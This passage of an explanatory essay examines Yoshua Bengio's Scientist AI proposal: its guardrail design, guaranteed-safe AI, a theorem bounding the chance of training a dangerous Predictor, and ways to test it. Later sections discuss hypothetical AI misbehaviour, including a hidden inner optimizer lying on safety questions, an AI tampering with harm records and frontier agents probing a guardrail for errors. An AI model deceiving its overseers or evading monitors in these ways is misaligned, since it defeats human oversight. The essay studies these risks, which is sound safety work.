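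Defenders of the proposal reply that agency is a matter of degree and depends heavily on training. An AI trained for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly be a powerful agent, because its training rewards distant results and gives it constant feedback from the world. Reinforcement learning on today's language models involves shorter tasks and looser feedback. A Predictor scored on the answers themselves is among the least agentic of these systems. Fornasiere and colleagues also treat their three properties as matters of degree, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The chess example does show that a line of code can turn a predictor into an agent, but Bengio intends to write that line himself. He needs the goal to be in the code, where people can read it, and not in the network.

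*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different worry. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. An honest Predictor gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it, so they remain free to refuse. A dangerous agent, by contrast, selects its output to bring about a result and adjusts if people try to prevent that result. The guardrail can also estimate the harm from releasing the plan. Neither protection helps much if the guardrail misses the danger and people copy the system's answers straight into a robot. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument.

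### Whether it can keep up with agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat systems that only advise, because people will pay to have work done for them and because an agent can improve itself by choosing what to look at and what to compute. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* similarly predicts that LawZero will always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore.

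Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can explore without an agentic Predictor. The Scaffold can search databases, run simulations and pass the results to the Predictor, as long as success is measured by the accuracy of the answer and not by any effect on the world. The system can learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than today's models because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causes that still hold when circumstances change, though only a comparison of trained systems can settle this. Wiblin doubted that it would be more capable, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were better. Bengio replied that companies did not yet understand the method, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics.

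The same critic also argued, on theoretical grounds, that no system can tell why two things occur together without acting on the world or making assumptions about causes. One may cause the other, a third may cause both, or the way someone collected the data may have created the link. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find: causes generally come before their effects, and people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that a system relying on these would only be indexing human knowledge, not doing science.

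The objection is right that somebody has to run experiments, but it does not have to be the Predictor. Reports of past experiments are already in the data, and the Predictor can help choose new ones. When two theories are equally likely, an experiment settles which is right if they predict opposite results and teaches nothing if they predict the same result. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system could rank experiments by how much they would teach and use the guardrail to reject harmful ones. He accepts that a system that selects and runs experiments is an agent, so full scientific discovery requires either the later agent version or people to do the laboratory work.

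### Beliefs the system never states

A network that learns mostly from what people say tends to answer as a person would. It may contain better information that never appears in its answers, and researchers call the problem of extracting that information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Developers cannot train the network to report its beliefs because they have no list of those beliefs to check its reports against. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that a model normally needs examples of a variable before people can query the model about it, and that nobody has such examples for hidden causes.

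Bengio proposes to avoid the problem by expressing the latent variables in ordinary language. The words in "the Earth is flat" mean the same in a hypothesis as in a recorded claim, so the system should be able to interpret hypotheses it has never seen. The Predictor also scores each intermediate statement in an explanation and uses the scores in its final estimate, so training penalises explanations that sound good but do not support the conclusion.

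Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what a network learns may be impossible to put into words. A Predictor could in principle explain its predictions well on almost every subject and still underestimate harm on the few questions that matter most. They argue that it would need to make many such errors that fit together to cause a catastrophe, and that training that never rewards this pattern is very unlikely to produce it by accident.

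## What the mathematics guarantees, and the link to guaranteed-safe AI

Bengio and his colleagues have tried to formalize the claim that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their attempt grew out of guaranteed-safe AI, a research approach that Bengio helped define in 2024. Under this approach, developers are expected to give a number, such as a maximum probability of harm, whereas most safety work offers test results.

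### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with Bengio among the co-authors, argued that testing cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the failures that matter. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposed guarantee has three components:

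- A world model predicts what the AI's outputs would do to the world.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier uses the world model to check the AI against the specification, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of traffic rules, and the world model would cover the road, the weather and other drivers. The verifier would show how rarely the car breaks the rules under those conditions.

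The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error chance of 1 in 10,000 per step, this minimum is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that world models good enough for the threats people worry about most will not exist soon. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered bugs in the code, not the landing. In biology, a leading simulation in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Harm is also hard to define. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, and it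 is unclear whether a specification should count that as misinformation. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that one proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Agustín Martínez Suñé replied to Dickson that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm. A commenter on Dickson's post added that nobody had called for simulating a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

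These replies work when people can list in advance what must not happen, but they are harder to apply to an AI that talks to people. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann wrote that the approach is for systems that might exploit human psychology, among others. A reader of her post asked how anyone could soundly model human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that allows each person a range of possible behaviour, and a verifier that checks safety across the whole range. But that range would have to include whatever a very persuasive AI could get people to do, so the verifier would approve hardly any conversations.

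Bengio avoids a formal definition of harm. His February 2024 *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes that people describe the harm they care about in natural language, perhaps through a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The AI would then consider every plausible interpretation of that description. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7, and they assign level 2 to a natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI. Bengio's proposal avoids much of Dickson's objection, but it requires trusting a neural network to understand the word "harm".

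Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple hoped that a network could prove that no plausible theory predicts serious harm from an action. Bengio agreed that a proof would be better, but he was also willing to search hard for a plausible theory that predicts such harm and take some confidence from not finding one.

Dalrymple pursued the stricter version in Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has since changed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier AI had advanced so fast that the agency would broaden its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). It now applies the tools to cybersecurity, with Ammann as programme director and Dalrymple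 as technical adviser. The change moves the programme toward software, where even Dickson thinks formal verification works. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI also lists ARIA among its funders.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio's own approach began with a simple rule that rejects an action if any plausible theory of the world predicts the action will cause major harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the rule rejects every action that the true theory predicts will cause such harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned the rule into a mathematical bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

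An invented example shows how it differs from taking an average. Three theories remain after the system has seen its data:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The average chance of harm is about 0.036, but under the most cautious theory it is 0.6. A guardrail that blocks anything above 0.1 would allow the action if it used the average but block it if it used the most cautious theory.

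The result depends on which theories count as plausible. The 2024 method ranks theories by posterior probability and sets a cut-off, α. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Theory C has a probability of 0.05, and the combined total is 1, so C is included if α is 0.05 or less. If α is 0.1, C is excluded, the cautious value falls to 0.02 and the action goes ahead.

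Bengio and colleagues proved that the probability of the true theory staying on the list throughout is at least 1 − α/p, where p is the probability the system gave that theory before seeing any data. If p is 0.2 and α is 0.01, the probability is at least 95%. But nobody knows p, because nobody knows which theory is true. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing 95% requires an α of 0.00000005. An α that small lets many more theories onto the list, probably including some far-fetched ones that predict disaster from harmless actions.

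The researchers saw this problem in a small experiment. A simulated agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a very low α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected very little and the agent often died. At values in between, the cautious rule performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment shows that the guardrail can be made safe by giving up reward, but it gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to an average with a strict threshold.

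The cautious rule has an advantage when an AI could tamper with the evidence. Two theories, "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm", fit the data equally well until the recording fails. Data alone cannot favour the first, but a low enough α very probably keeps both under consideration. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the system can avoid tampering even though it has never seen an example of it.

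All of this fails if the true theory was never considered. Suppose C is true but missing from the table. The other two then share all the probability, the cautious value is 0.02, and the guardrail allows an action with a 60% chance of harm. More data cannot fix this, because the system only redistributes probability among the theories it has. In his February 2024 post, Bengio called missing theories the really serious danger. A network cannot find them by sampling its own ideas, since it gives them almost no probability. He suggested a more exploratory search, and training on the scientific literature so that the system would miss only theories that people had missed too. That would be an improvement, but a new technology's dangers may be ones that nobody has a theory about yet.

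### A bound on what training produces

By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had defined the guardrail by the Predictor's overall estimate, which averages over theories, instead of by the most cautious theory. In the example, the guardrail would start from an estimate of 0.036. It could still block the answer. If withholding the answer carried a 0.1% risk of harm, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 37. The guardrail's caution now depends on a strict threshold and an honest estimate.

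Dalrymple and colleagues accept an AI produced by any method, provided that the verifier can check it. In Scientist AI, the guardrail is the Predictor itself, so the 2026 theorem instead concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers over a whole deployment would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, groups that are about equally far from the Bayesian posterior according to the training objective. Theorem 5.26 then states:

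chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when the networks are still random, before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction within a band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, the invented figures look like this:

| C_bad | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor |
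|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 100%, so the bound is useless |

The proof is a few lines of algebra showing that if the limit holds in every band, it holds for any mixture of bands. It assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and it does not show that either factor is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice.

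They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users badly, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

The independence matters, and the authors say that the theorem does not assume it. Errors in a neural network often share a cause. If one Predictor in a thousand had wrongly learned that replies of this kind are harmless, that one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be at least one in a thousand. Because C_bad is at least 1, the bound could then never reach the 99.999% confidence that Bengio wants. The authors concede that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the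 training objective, though they think a mistake this broad would conflict with too much other evidence to be common.

The argument for a small C_bad is that, under consequence invariance, nothing steers training directly toward dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if something it rewards, such as skill at prediction, correlated with danger.

### Could training create a hidden optimizer?

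A network trained for one purpose might develop an inner optimizer, an internal process that pursues a different purpose. In the Predictor, such a process could underestimate harm whenever that helped its goal. A good Predictor also has to model scheming people to predict them, so it would already represent much of what a schemer needs to know.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can model a schemer without acting as one. It keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. A hidden optimizer would also have to show up in the written explanations or produce a pattern of errors that training penalises.

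However, the penalty could be very small. If 1% of training questions concern safety and the optimizer lies on one in a million of those, its lies affect one training question in 100 million. The argument therefore relies mainly on the assumption that both factors are small, meaning that such optimizers are rare and training does not favour them. If training did favour them, C_bad would be large and the theorem, though still true, would offer no protection.

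For readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad, there is a weaker result that doesn't need it. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, which has no goals of its own. If the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor becomes safe too. But this result describes the limit of training, and a developer has to stop before reaching it.

### What the theorem leaves out

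Even the posterior may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues judge danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by the harm that would actually occur. If the data contains too little about some hazard, the posterior may underestimate it, and a Predictor that faithfully matches that underestimate counts as safe. The problem of the missing theory therefore remains. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the total risk from many answers stays acceptable.

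The safety argument does not cover people who misuse honest answers, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or adversarial queries. It also does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor, interactions between several Predictors, or training data that somebody has rigged. The argument assumes contextualization, which still lacks a finished algorithm.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges most of these limits and describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee". But in the same announcement, LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The theorem gives little support for that use. It does not cover adversarial queries, which a frontier agent would produce if it looked for its guardrail's mistakes. Nor does it cover systems that start from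 an existing language model, as the stopgap guardrail would.

### How to test the assumptions

The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work. Bengio wants to train small models first, and he and his colleagues also suggest fine-tuning existing language models with the new objective and contextualized data. If those models became more honest or reasoned better, that would be evidence for the method.

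Other proposed tests check the assumptions themselves. To test whether C_bad is small, researchers can compare networks with the same loss and see whether anything training responds to, such as gradient size, predicts which networks are dangerous. If it does, training could be favouring the dangerous ones by accident.

Another test is to train many Predictors and try to provoke each one into dangerous behaviour. Finding many dangerous ones in a single loss band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove much less, as the authors recognise. A thousand independent training runs without a dangerous Predictor would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of producing one is below about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to 0.001% would take about 300,000 runs, even if the testers never missed a dangerous Predictor. This test is infeasible for full-scale models that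 cost billions of dollars each, so confidence in them would have to come from theory and from whatever results carry over from smaller models.
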